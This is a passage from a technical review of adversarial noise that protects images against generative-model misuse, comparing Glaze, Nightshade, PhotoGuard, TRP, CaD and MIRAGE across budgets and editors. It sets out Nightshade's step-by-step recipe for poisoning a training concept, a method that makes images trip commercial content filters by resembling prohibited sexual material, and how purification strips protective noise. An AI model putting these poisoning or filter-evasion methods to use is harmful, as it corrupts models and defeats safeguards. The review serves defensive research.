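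‖r − rₜ‖₂² = ‖r‖₂² − 2⟨r, rₜ⟩ + ‖rₜ‖₂²

The first term is the magnitude of the residual, which is also the misuser's training loss. The second measures how well the residual aligns with the target, and the third is constant. Minimizing the whole expression turns the residual in the chosen direction but also shrinks it, which does part of the misuser's work. AdvDM raises the magnitude and ignores direction. Park and colleagues' target residual projection (TRP) loss keeps only the alignment:

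L_TRP = −⟨r, rₜ⟩ / ‖rₜ‖₂

Minimizing this makes the residual as long as possible in the direction of rₜ without penalizing its total length. The researchers tested the alternatives with the same search and a budget of 12/255, using four pictures for each of ten people and ten artists. Lower scores in the last two columns mean better protection.

| Objective | Length of residual | Face score | Style similarity |
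|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.5 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Magnitude only (AdvDM) | 57.4 | 0.346 | 0.383 |
| Squared distance, target latent (ACE) | 48.5 | 0.255 | 0.311 |
| Projection, target latent | 51.4 | 0.247 | 0.307 |
| Squared distance, target residual | 33.2 | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| Projection, target residual (TRP) | 52.1 | 0.069 | 0.157 |

AdvDM's objective produced the longest residual but little protection, which fits the argument about direction. Using squared distance to the target residual as the objective made the residual shorter than it was on unprotected pictures, as the decomposition predicts.

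The argument doesn't explain why projection onto ACE's target has a face score more than three times as high as TRP's, even though it also gives every picture a shared direction and a residual of almost the same length. Park and colleagues conclude that rₜ is a better direction, but they don't derive this result. They also measured alignment only with rₜ, so their figures don't show how consistently ACE's errors follow ACE's own target. In all of these tests, the misuser fine-tuned the same base model that the noise targeted.

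### How Nightshade poisons a concept

Nightshade is meant to change what a model generates for a given word, so that a prompt for a dog, for example, produces a cat.

1. From a large collection of captioned pictures, take the 5,000 captions that the model's text encoder places closest to "dog", and draw some at random.
2. Ask the model for "a photo of cat" and keep the results as anchors.
3. Pair each real dog picture x with an anchor a, and change it by solving

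   minimize over δ: ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − 0.07, 0)

   where F extracts the features that the image generator works with.
4. Publish the changed pictures with their original captions.

A person who checks a perturbed picture sees a dog and a caption about a dog, but the features a model extracts from the picture resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with cats.

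Nightshade's formula has the same form as Glaze's, but poisoning a model with Glaze took 800 images, about as many as simply pairing dog captions with cat pictures. Shan and colleagues needed only about 100 with Nightshade. The attack succeeded 70 to 80% of the time with 50 images and more than 84% of the time with 200. Nightshade needs fewer images because its poison is consistent, with captions that all focus on one concept and anchors that are typical examples of another.

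These numbers come mostly from already trained models that were updated with 100,000 new pictures. About 0.1% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic are paired with the word "dog", so an update of that size would include roughly 100 ordinary dog pictures, about as many as the poisoned ones. For models trained from scratch, the number of poison images needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of the concept and related ones. The already trained models had been trained on an average of 986,000 such pictures per concept. If the 2% ratio also held at that scale, poisoning a new model during its initial training would take almost 20,000 images. Most artists don't have that many, so many owners would have to poison the same concept.

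The damage can spread to related words, as when poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts for dragons. With 250 concepts poisoned at once, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt.

### Why classification budgets don't carry over

A classifier only has to choose a label. Suppose a simple one computes f(x) = w·x + b and labels an image "cat" when the result is positive. Noise with an ℓ∞ size of |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ is enough to move a correctly labeled image to the decision boundary, and slightly more noise makes the label wrong, even though nearly everything else about the image is intact.

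Unlike a classifier, a generator has no decision boundary, and its encoder has to keep most of the picture. Training teaches the encoder and decoder to reproduce their input, so that D(E(x)) ≈ x. If they did this equally well on a protected picture x + δ, its latent would decode to x + δ, which looks like x, and the noise would achieve very little. Encoder attacks therefore have to find protected pictures that the encoder and decoder reproduce badly. By contrast, face recognition models can discard clothing, background and lighting, which leaves an attacker fewer features to overcome.

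The Glaze paper argues from this that producing the same shift in features takes a larger perturbation budget in a text-to-image model than in a classifier. It cites earlier work in which attacks that fooled classifiers were much less effective against autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. It also reports that Fawkes and LowKey, tools against face recognition, did not prevent mimicry even when their noise was highly visible.

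This evidence is inconclusive. Distances in two models' feature spaces have no common unit, so it is unclear what "the same shift" would be. Shan and colleagues also give a different main reason for the failure of Fawkes and LowKey, which is that these tools alter features unrelated to style. And small budgets can be enough when the owner has the misuser's model. Xue and Chen found that noise at 4/255, well within the range used in classification research, clearly degraded Stable Diffusion's edits. The difference in budget may be real, but nobody seems to have measured it in a fair comparison.

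The designers also claim that a partial shift in style is enough for protection. Generators interpolate between styles, so a model that has learned a partly wrong style produces a blend, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes. A mimic can't pass off such a blend as the artist's work.

Their survey supports this for style. When Stable Diffusion imitated artists who had not used Glaze, participants rated protection as successful less than 5% of the time, compared with over 93% when the artists had used it. Ratings were also high when only a quarter of an artist's work carried the noise. This result is even more relevant, because a model trained on mostly clean pictures has probably learned a mixture. But the ratings partly reflect how good the imitation is in general. With DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator, participants called the protection successful about 30% of the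 time even when there was none. Someone who needs only a rough imitation may also accept a blend that professional artists reject.

A partial shift protects a face much less. With the older tools, Park and colleagues saw noise and odd textures over the generated portraits, but the person usually remained recognizable. Such distortion offers little protection to someone whose likeness appears in a sexual deepfake.

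Classifiers and generators also differ in how well noise carries over from one model to another. Classifiers trained on the same task tend to learn similar boundaries, so noise computed on several of them often works on one the attacker has never seen. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, argue that this does not hold for generators. They compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design that many face-swapping tools use, and found that the gradients for attacking the two were nearly at right angles.

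Gradients at right angles share the noise budget but don't cancel, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that they interfere destructively is too strong. If the two gradients are equally strong and their pixel values are independent and normally distributed, noise that follows the sign of their sum initially affects each model about 71% as much as noise computed for that model alone. But an image's owner usually computes noise for only one model, and that noise has almost no initial effect on the other. Zhang and colleagues propose attacking every model's encoder with the same target image. This extends PhotoGuard's idea to several models, but the owner still needs access to every encoder.

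### The encoder as the weak point

Xue and Chen tested whether diffusion models in general are easy to disrupt, or only those that work on latents. They attacked both kinds by raising the noise-prediction error and then had the models edit the protected pictures. They scored the edits with FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, with a higher score meaning worse edits.

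| Model | Works on | FID, clean pictures | FID, noise at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 225 |
| DiT | latents | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, stage I | pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, stage II | pixels | 85 | 86 |

The noise barely affected the pixel models. PhotoGuard's attack on the whole editing process and an attack of the same form as ACE also failed against them. The type of denoiser doesn't explain the difference, because DiT uses a transformer while Stable Diffusion uses an older kind of network called a U-Net.

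Xue and Chen attribute the disruption to the encoder, which can make the change to the latent up to ten times as large as the change to the pixels. Suppose an editor mixes in random noise with a typical size of 0.5. A change of 8 pixel levels is about 0.06 on the usual scale from −1 to 1, so it would be lost in the noise, which the denoiser has learned to remove. A latent change ten times as large would be about 0.6, which is larger than the noise.

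Other results also suggest that the encoder is easier to disrupt than the denoiser. Peng and colleagues report that when the latent was changed directly in the work on SDS, without going through the encoder, the denoiser was hard to disrupt even with a larger budget. In Xue and Chen's comparison of tools on Stable Diffusion, PhotoGuard's noise raised the FID of edits from 166 to 375, while AdvDM's raised it only to 297. TRP targets the denoiser's residual, but it is not a counterexample, because its noise still has to pass through the encoder and can exploit the same weakness.

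The evidence that pixel models resist these attacks is weaker than the table suggests. DeepFloyd's stage II enlarges a 64×64 image to 256×256, and the researchers attacked only the large image while giving the model a clean copy of the small one. Someone who has only the protected file can't supply that clean copy. The tests on the other two pixel models are better evidence, but the failure of existing attacks doesn't prove that no attack would work.

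Nightshade's results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Shan and colleagues report that it poisoned DeepFloyd too, although that model works on pixels. In pixels, a poisoned dog picture should still be a dog with faint noise, so it is not clear why the model would learn to draw a cat from it. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Xue and Chen tested their attacks on editing rather than training.

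If the encoder is the weak point, noise computed on one model should also work on others that share its encoder. Park and colleagues computed noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned two other versions on the protected faces. On version 2.1, which inherited the encoder, PhotoGuard still lowered the face score from 0.454 to 0.191. On Stable Diffusion XL, which has a new encoder, the score was 0.687 with PhotoGuard and 0.662 without protection. Four other older tools also failed on XL, and only Park and colleagues' own tool kept some effect, with a score of 0.461. XL also has a new denoiser and new text encoders, so the new image encoder may not be the only reason the older tools failed.

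### Transformer-based editors

Newer generators differ more from the models that the early tools were designed for. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computed noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it on Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer. Every method compared, including the paper's own, tended to protect less well on Stable Diffusion 3.

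The problem isn't only one of transfer. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, computed noise directly on two recent open editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. These editors convert the instruction, the uploaded photograph and the unfinished output into small units called tokens. At each layer, every output token divides its attention among all three groups, and the shares add up to 1:

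attention to text + attention to output + attention to photograph = 1

An earlier defence, DeContext, reduces the share of attention that goes to the photograph so that the editor does not retain the person's likeness. Abdel Magid and colleagues object that the editor can still carry out the request because the freed attention goes to the instruction and the output. An average over the whole picture can also miss small regions. FLUX Kontext divides a 512 × 512 photograph into 1,024 tokens, and in one full-body example the face covered only 49 of them.

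Their own method, Copying-as-Defense (CaD), does the reverse. If m is the share of attention that an output token gives to the photograph, CaD solves

minimize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: average of (1 − m)²

over all output tokens in the first few layers. With m close to 1, there is almost no attention left for the instruction, and the editor tends to return a rough copy of the photograph. When the researchers forced this attention pattern by hand and supplied a plain black picture, the output turned black too.

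The evaluation used 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body photographs, with 15 edits per image and a perturbation budget of 12/255. An AI model judged whether each edit had succeeded.

| Noise aimed at | FLUX, portraits | FLUX, full-body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full-body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| Encoder (PhotoGuard) | 78% | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| Prediction error (Diff-PGD) | 52% | 44% | 53% | 48% |
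| Less attention to the photograph (DeContext) | 21% | 25% | 60% | 66% |
| More attention to the photograph (CaD) | 16% | 5% | 18% | 56% |

The encoder attack hardly affected the success rate, even though it had full access to each editor's encoder. The newer encoders compress pictures less, which may make them harder to disrupt, but Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test this. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduces the 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 picture to 16,384, a factor of 48. FLUX Kontext keeps 65,536 values and FIBO Edit 49,152, factors of 12 and 16.

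FIBO Edit still edited full-body photographs protected with PhotoGuard's noise, but the edited face looked less like the person. The similarity between the original and edited faces fell from 0.84 to 0.46. Whether this helps depends on what the owner fears, since the person may still be recognizable from the clothes, the setting or a caption.

Abdel Magid and colleagues say that lowering attention is often the wrong choice. Their evidence is strong for the early layers. On full-body photographs edited with FLUX, lowering attention in those layers left 80.7% of edits successful, while raising it left 5.1%. But DeContext lowers attention in later layers and cut the success rate to 25%, so lowering attention can also protect a picture. On full-body photographs edited with FIBO, the simpler attack on prediction error did better than either raising or lowering attention.

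Other recent work looks for targets that do not depend on one instruction or one editor. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that later denoising may weaken a disturbance made midway through the process. Their method therefore estimates the finished edit from intermediate points and pushes that estimate away from the edit of the clean picture. On two editors, it beat the methods they compared it with, including on instructions not used to compute the noise. *DiE-VL* (2026) attacks the vision-language model that several newer editors use to interpret the photograph and the instruction, so an owner needs that shared model but not the editors' generators.

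### Commercial editors and their filters

Nasery and colleagues tested protective noise on three commercial image editors in June 2026. They computed the noise on an open model, FLUX.2 Klein, with a budget of 16/255, then submitted the protected pictures to the editors. PhotoGuard's noise degraded the open model's output, but few edits failed on the commercial editors. The table shows the share of edits that failed.

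| Method | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, whole editor | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| TDAE, designed to transfer | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

Some of the failures in the first three rows were probably not caused by the noise, because editors sometimes fail on unprotected pictures too.

To trigger a service's content filter, the researchers' own method, MIRAGE, uses images and captions of prohibited material, mainly sexual content, and maximizes the similarity between the protected picture and this material in a group of open models:

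maximize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: Σᵢ average over y of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y))

Here Fᵢ turns an image or caption into a feature vector in model i, and y runs over the prohibited examples. The owner doesn't need access to the service's filter, because noise that fools many open models often fools an unknown model trained for a similar task.

At the same budget, attacking a classifier worked far better than attacking a generator. The comparison isn't entirely even, because MIRAGE used many surrogate models and random image transformations during its search, while the other methods used a single surrogate. Still, a filter has a decision boundary that a generator lacks. Once an image crosses it, the service refuses the edit, regardless of the instruction or the generator.

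## How protection and visibility change with the budget

A larger budget usually gives more protection, but the gain depends on the objective and tends to shrink at higher budgets. In one recent test on faces, protection improved most between 4/255 and 8/255, the range in which many viewers also begin to notice noise in photographs. The measurements below assume that the person misusing the image does not try to clean it before feeding it to a generator.

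### What artists accepted from Glaze

In 2023, Shan and colleagues measured how well Glaze protected at several LPIPS budgets and how much noise artists would accept. To measure protection, they trained models on the protected work of 13 artists. They showed participants four imitations beside four originals, asked them to rate the protection on a five-step scale, and counted the answers "successful" and "very successful". They also measured protection automatically, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to pick the three most likely genres for each imitation. They counted the protection as successful if the artist's own genre was not among the three.

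In a test of acceptance, 1,156 artists saw three random pairs of original and protected artworks and were asked whether they would post the protected version on their own website.

| LPIPS budget | Artists who rated the protection successful | Imitations that CLIP placed in other genres | Artists willing to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.6% | 2.4% | – |
| 0.03 | – | – | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% | over 92% |
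| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% | – |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 32.8% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 improved the success rate by less than three percentage points, while the share of artists willing to post the picture fell by about 60 points. If willingness and success are unrelated, about 86 in 100 artists would both post the picture and have it successfully protected at 0.05, compared with 32 in 100 at 0.2. Shan and colleagues chose 0.05 for their experiments. The ratings include no budget between zero and 0.05, so they don't show how little noise would have been enough.

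The success rates also depend on how the misuser trains the model. On Scenario, a commercial service that trained style models by an undisclosed method, over 92% of ratings were still favourable at a budget of 0.05. But Hönig and colleagues got much weaker protection from Glaze when they fine-tuned with a standard public script.

Some artists accept noise they can see. Shan and colleagues describe the noise at a budget of 0.2 as clearly visible, yet about a third of the artists would have posted images with it. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." Over 80% said they had already used watermarks or lowered the resolution of their online work. The researchers consider both measures more disruptive to the picture than Glaze.

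Many artists would therefore accept visible noise in return for protection. The survey doesn't show how much noise they would accept for weaker protection, or whether they would be stricter about their own pictures than about the random examples they saw. A designer could let each artist choose a budget, since a third of them would accept four times the default.

Hönig and colleagues compared Glaze 1.1.1 and 2.0 on drawings by a cartoonist and found that the newer version adds more visible noise, spread evenly over the picture. In the release notes, Glaze's developers promised stronger protection, especially for art with smooth surfaces, which have little texture to mask the noise.

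### Eight methods from 4/255 to 16/255

Ye and colleagues ran their eight methods at four ℓ∞ budgets, using four photographs of each of 50 people. PSNR fell from 38.4–41.5 dB at 4/255 to 27.1–29.0 dB at 16/255. On the 0–255 pixel scale, this corresponds to typical changes of about 2 to 3 levels at the lower budget and 9 to 11 at the higher one. LPIPS rose from 0.06–0.12 to 0.39–0.46.

If a method always used the same share of its budget, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 would lower PSNR by 12 dB. The actual drop ranged from 9.6 dB for FSGM to 14.0 dB for MetaCloak, which is why MetaCloak fell from first to fourth on PSNR.

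The researchers measured protection by training DreamBooth models on the protected photographs and scoring the models' output with FID. A higher score suggests better protection.

| ℓ∞ budget | Average FID of all eight | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | FSGM | SimAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 200 | – | – | – | – |
| 4/255 | 283 | 266 | 275 | 280 | 324 |
| 8/255 | 351 | 355 | 373 | 313 | 356 |
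| 12/255 | 395 | 407 | 429 | 361 | 377 |
| 16/255 | 416 | 422 | 449 | 362 | 393 |

The first four levels raised the average FID by 83 points and the last four by only 21. SimAC gave the strongest protection by this measure at 4/255, but MetaCloak gained much more from the larger budget and overtook it at 8/255. FSGM gained almost nothing between 12/255 and 16/255.

The benchmark's main text gives an FID of 200 for unprotected pictures, and by that baseline all eight methods had some effect at the lowest budget, 4/255. The appendix lists 283 instead, which would mean that five of the methods gave no protection at that budget. The appendix figure is almost certainly a mistake, because every number in its row, for all eight measures, equals the average of the eight methods at 4/255.

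Outputs with a high FID may still show the person. LIQE, an automatic quality model that Ye and colleagues also used, includes a score for whether a picture shows a human scene. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, this score fell from 0.85 to 0.23 for MetaCloak, but only from 0.94 to 0.88 for FSGM. The pictures generated under FSGM therefore probably still showed people, even though their FID was far above the unprotected level.

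Results also varied considerably from person to person. Ye and colleagues attribute this mostly to DreamBooth, which is very sensitive to the photographs it trains on. An owner therefore can't predict from an average how well a given budget will protect their pictures.

### The same budget with different objectives

Scores based on face recognition are closer to what a person in a photograph cares about. Park and colleagues trained a model on four protected photographs of each of 20 people, all at a budget of 12/255, and generated 16 pictures per person. The face score is the share of those pictures with a detectable face multiplied by the faces' similarity to the real person, so a lower score means better protection. They measured similarity by comparing each face's vector from a face recognition network with the average vector of the person's clean photographs.

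The comparison includes Park and colleagues' own tool, PDM (protective diffusion model). Most protective tools search for new noise for every picture, but PDM generates it directly in about one second. Park and colleagues trained PDM on 10,000 perturbations that PGD had found with their TRP objective, then trained it further on the objective itself. They also tested a version with the noise scaled down.

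| Noise | PSNR | LPIPS | Pictures without a face | Similarity | Face score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5% | 0.454 | 0.443 |
| SDS(−) | 35.6 dB | 0.174 | 0.6% | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| MetaCloak | 34.6 dB | 0.240 | 3.4% | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| ACE | 35.5 dB | 0.198 | 13.8% | 0.214 | 0.185 |
| PhotoGuard | 34.6 dB | 0.226 | 15.9% | 0.175 | 0.151 |
| PDM, scaled down | 35.1 dB | 0.191 | 26.6% | 0.119 | 0.084 |
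| PDM | 33.6 dB | 0.244 | 39.4% | 0.106 | 0.061 |

With PhotoGuard, 84% of the generated pictures still contain a face, so it works mainly by making that face look like someone else. PDM does this too, but removes the face from many more pictures. The face score has no agreed value below which nobody would recognize the person, so it is better for ranking tools than for showing that someone is anonymous.

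Scaling down PDM's noise makes it fainter but weakens the protection. The typical change falls from 5.4 to 4.5 levels, and the face score rises from 0.061 to 0.084. The weaker version still protects faces better than PhotoGuard, and its noise is less visible by both PSNR and LPIPS. It also protects paintings better, but there its noise is less visible than PhotoGuard's by only one of the two measures.

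SDS(−), the version that lowers the denoiser's loss, scored slightly worse than no protection, but this doesn't show that the noise helped the misuser. The unprotected score was 0.443 for all 20 people and 0.406 for the first ten, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance or to the choice of people.

Ye and colleagues got quite different results for SDS, which reached an FID of 412 at 12/255, about the same as PhotoGuard. They do not specify which version of SDS they ran, and they used DreamBooth, whereas Park and colleagues trained LoRA layers. A difference in either the SDS version or the training method might explain the gap.

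The misuser's method can matter as much as the tool's objective. Xiong and colleagues tried RotGuard at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and chose 8/255, because 4/255 allowed too little disruption of the face and 16/255 risked visible distortion. They then tested the 8/255 noise against nine personalization methods, averaging the similarity scores from three face recognition networks.

The noise was computed on a version of IP-Adapter, which copies a face from a reference photograph without fine-tuning. It reduced the similarity from 0.608 to 0.253 against that version and from 0.600 to 0.166 against InstantID, which also needs no fine-tuning, but only from 0.636 to 0.574 against DreamBooth. The same budget therefore reduced the similarity by 72% in the best case and 10% in the worst, and the image's owner cannot control which method a misuser picks.

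### Why some objectives waste a larger budget

Park and colleagues also varied the budget for two objectives that steer the denoiser's residual toward the same target. "Matching" minimizes the squared distance between the residual and the target, while "projection" (TRP) only pushes the residual toward the target's direction. They used ten people and ten artists.

| ℓ∞ budget | Residual length, matching | Face score, matching | Residual length, projection | Face score, projection | Style similarity, projection |
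|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 40.5 | 0.406 | 40.5 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| 2/255 | 38.6 | 0.434 | 43.0 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| 4/255 | 36.9 | 0.464 | 46.0 | 0.338 | 0.398 |
| 8/255 | 34.5 | 0.457 | 49.8 | 0.134 | 0.248 |
| 12/255 | 33.2 | 0.360 | 52.1 | 0.069 | 0.157 |
| 16/255 | 32.5 | 0.316 | 53.7 | 0.035 | 0.133 |

At budgets up to 8/255, matching gave no protection on faces. At 16/255, it was only about as good as projection at 4/255, although its noise could be four times as strong. An owner who used matching at 16/255 would have a visibly noisier picture than with projection at 4/255, and hardly any more protection.

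Matching also shortens the residual, which leaves the misuser less to do. A larger budget lets the search get closer to an exact match, and in these experiments this shortened the residual further. Projection has no such end point, so the search can use any extra budget to lengthen the residual in the chosen direction.

Even projection had no effect on faces at 2/255, the budget at which viewers are least likely to notice the noise among those researchers have tested. It improved most between 4/255 and 8/255, where the face score fell from 0.338 to 0.134. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, noise became much easier to see over the same range. Nobody has tested TRP's noise with viewers, so its detection rates may differ. But if they are similar, an owner has to choose between noise that few people notice and noise that strongly disrupts personalization.

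A better objective could protect images at a smaller budget. Xu and colleagues designed HAAD to work at 4/255. TRP at 8/255 had a lower face score than PhotoGuard at 12/255 on the same ten people (0.134 against 0.172).

### Editing at different budgets

Small budgets seem to protect better against editing, at least when the owner has access to the same editor as the misuser. Zhang and colleagues edited protected faces with SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and denoises it with a new prompt, and with StarGAN, a GAN that changes features such as hair colour. They compared each result with the edit of the original photograph using MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM computed at several scales. A lower score means the protective perturbation changed the edit more.

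| ℓ∞ budget | SDEdit | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.852 | 0.999 |
| 2/255 | 0.646 | 0.592 |
| 4/255 | 0.583 | 0.554 |
| 8/255 | 0.481 | 0.426 |
| 16/255 | 0.405 | 0.291 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that very little noise produces most of the effect. By this score, a budget of 2/255 produces 58% of the change seen at 16/255 for StarGAN and 46% for SDEdit, so their conclusion is slightly overstated for SDEdit. Returns still diminish as the budget grows. On SDEdit, the first two levels lower the score by about 0.1 each, while the last eight lower it by about 0.01 each.

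Protecting against editing may take less noise than protecting against personalization because the generator's weights don't change in response to the noise. The two kinds of test also measure different things. MS-SSIM falls whenever the edit comes out differently, even if the picture is still usable.

Gu and colleagues measured how much protection at a budget of 8/255 changed an edit and how often the edit failed. On an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, AdvDM and Mist changed the output by almost the same amount, with PSNRs of 13.5 and 14.1 dB relative to the edit of the unprotected image. Two AI models checked whether each edit ignored the instruction or was badly degraded. Both classified 84% of the edits as failures with AdvDM, but only 56% with Mist. Gu and colleagues report no failure rate for unprotected images, so these figures may include edits that would have failed anyway.

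They also varied the budget for their own tool, SPIN. Raising it above 8/255 changed the edits little more but made the noise in the protected picture more visible. At 8/255, the noise made 90% of edits fail with the instruction used to compute it and 85% fail with five other instructions.

On newer editors, the right objective can make a larger budget unnecessary. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 on FLUX.1 Kontext. At 8/255, almost no edits of full-body photographs succeeded against their method, CaD, while more than half succeeded against DeContext and Diff-PGD. Those two tools did better at 12/255, but PhotoGuard still had no effect on the success rate, even though it changed the photographs substantially, with a PSNR of about 29 dB.

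### Edits that follow the prompt better

Noise can even make an edit match its instruction more closely. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) tested PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without fine-tuning. In one experiment, they used rewritten photo captions as prompts, ranging from "close" ones, such as replacing a girl entering a wooden cabin with a boy entering a brick house, to "far" ones that described an unrelated scene, such as two cats on a couch. In other experiments, they asked for a change of style.

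They edited the clean and protected versions with the same prompts and used two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, to measure how well each result matched the prompt. The table gives the share of pictures for which the edit of the protected version matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the clean one.

| Tool and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, photographs, close prompt | 54% | 62% |
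| PhotoGuard, photographs, far prompt | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, photographs, new style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, paintings, new style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, paintings, new style | 54% | 57% |

If the noise made no difference to the match, the share would be around 50%, or slightly more because ties count. The effect is therefore clear for PhotoGuard on style changes and small for Mist and Glaze. Glaze's developers built it to disrupt fine-tuning, so its failure to prevent a style edit is little evidence of how well it works for that purpose.

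Tang and colleagues suggest that protective noise leaves the latent noisier during editing, so the denoiser replaces more of the picture with new content guided by the prompt. They tested this by replacing PhotoGuard's noise with random noise that had a standard deviation of 5, and prompt matching again improved in every setting. If that is 5 of the 256 levels, the random noise was about as strong as typical PGD noise at 12/255. But they give no budget for the three protective tools, so these results can't show whether the effect grows or shrinks with the budget.

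The experiment also did not measure how much of the owner's picture survived, because CLIP-S and PAC-S++ compare the output only with the prompt. If the editor replaces the photographed girl with a boy and a brick house, the output matches the prompt better even though she is gone. Removing her would protect someone who fears a fake photograph of herself, but it would not help a photographer whose composition the misuser wants to reuse, if the composition survives the edit. Tang and colleagues show examples in which the edits keep content from the original, but they did not measure how often this happens or whether faces remain recognizable.

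## Why small perturbations can be removed before misuse

Someone who wants to misuse a protected image can first process it to weaken the perturbation, a step that researchers call purification. Current image models can remove most or all of the protection that hard-to-see noise provides. Purification works partly because the perturbation is small and partly because the misuser acts after the owner has published the image. A larger perturbation budget can help only with the first problem.

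### How purification works

Purification usually disrupts the protective perturbation and then redraws the image. PGD tunes hundreds of thousands of small changes so that their effects add up inside a network, which only works if most of them keep their sign and position. Compression, resizing or random noise disrupts many of them at once. A generative model then turns the disrupted image into a similar one that resembles its training data. Those data consist almost entirely of ordinary images, so the model tends to leave out the protective noise along with the random noise.

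It would be natural to think that the random noise simply drowns the perturbation, but a calculation shows otherwise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to a 512 × 512 colour image, has a length of about

0.1 × √786,432 ≈ 88.7

which is about three times the 27.8 of the largest perturbation at 8/255. Now suppose an observer has both the original x and the protected version x + δ, receives a noisy copy of one of them, and has to say which it is. The observer subtracts x and measures how far the remainder extends in the direction of δ. The answer averages 27.8 if the copy came from the protected picture and 0 if it came from the original. Random noise spreads its length over 786,432 directions, so along any one of them its standard deviation is only 0.1. The two cases therefore lie

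27.8 / 0.1 ≈ 278

standard deviations apart, and the observer would practically never be wrong. To bring them within one standard deviation of each other, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 28, on a scale where the step from black to white is 1.

The noisy copy therefore still contains the information that separates the two pictures. A purifier removes the perturbation anyway because it doesn't know δ and relies on what it has learned about natural images. A simple model shows how. Suppose that clean pictures typically vary by an amount s in some pattern, and that the added noise has a standard deviation of σ. The best linear estimate of the clean picture keeps only the fraction

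s² / (s² + σ²)

of whatever the noisy picture contains in that pattern. For fine grain with s = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the fraction is about 1%, so a protective change of 0.03 shrinks to 0.0003. For a broad pattern with s = 1, such as a shadow across a face, the fraction is 99% and the same change survives almost intact. Real purifiers know far more about pictures than this formula does, but they have the same tendency to erase what is rare in clean pictures. They can therefore also erase genuine fine detail, such as an artist's brushwork.

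The best-known method, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and lets a diffusion model remove it. Hönig and colleagues summarize a theorem by DiffPure's developers, Nie and colleagues, as showing that this is likely to weaken an adversarial perturbation under idealized conditions. The reason is that adding the same kind of noise to clean and perturbed pictures makes the two groups statistically more similar. For a single known pair, a standard measure of the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). In the example above it is about 38,700, and doubling the noise lowers it to about 9,700. The pair only becomes hard to tell apart when the measure falls to around 1. At any noise level that leaves the picture usable, the difference is still very large for an observer who knows both versions, so removing the perturbation also depends on the model that redraws the picture.

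### Why an invisible change leaves a usable picture within reach

If the perturbation δ is truly invisible, viewers cannot tell the published picture x + δ from the original x, which a generator can process normally. At least one unprotected image therefore looks the same as the published one, so removing the protection need not visibly change the picture.

The misuser can use any image in S that the generator handles normally, and doesn't have to find x itself. Someone who wants to copy an artist's style, a person's face or the composition of a photograph needs only what is visible, and every image in S shows that equally well.

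This shows that a usable image exists, but not that anyone can find it. But such images are probably common. PGD needs many steps to find a disruptive perturbation, whereas random changes of the same size are usually much less disruptive, as Szegedy and colleagues found with classifiers. A model that redraws the picture independently of δ is therefore likely to produce a usable image. The result can even be slightly outside S, because a misuser may accept a little softness.

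If the perturbation is visible, x lies outside S and the guarantee no longer holds, but that alone doesn't protect the picture. A person who sees grain over a portrait can imagine the portrait without it, and a model may be able to generate the clean portrait.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that invisible watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify where an image came from, persist through recompression and format conversion. They do so even though an unmarked image that looks the same must exist, as it must for protective noise. The detector's owner knows what to look for, so the detector can add up faint traces from the whole picture, like the observer in the calculation above. Protective noise has no such detector and has to disrupt whichever network the misuser picks.

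Even watermarks often fail once a model redraws the picture. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that adding noise and reconstructing the image removes watermarks hidden in its pixels, and confirmed this on four schemes. They suggest marks that preserve only the image's general meaning as a possible alternative. Such marks can change the content considerably without anyone noticing, because viewers never see the unmarked version. That version then lies outside S, so the argument no longer applies. These marks suit a company marking its own generator's output better than a photographer who wants to publish a particular photograph.

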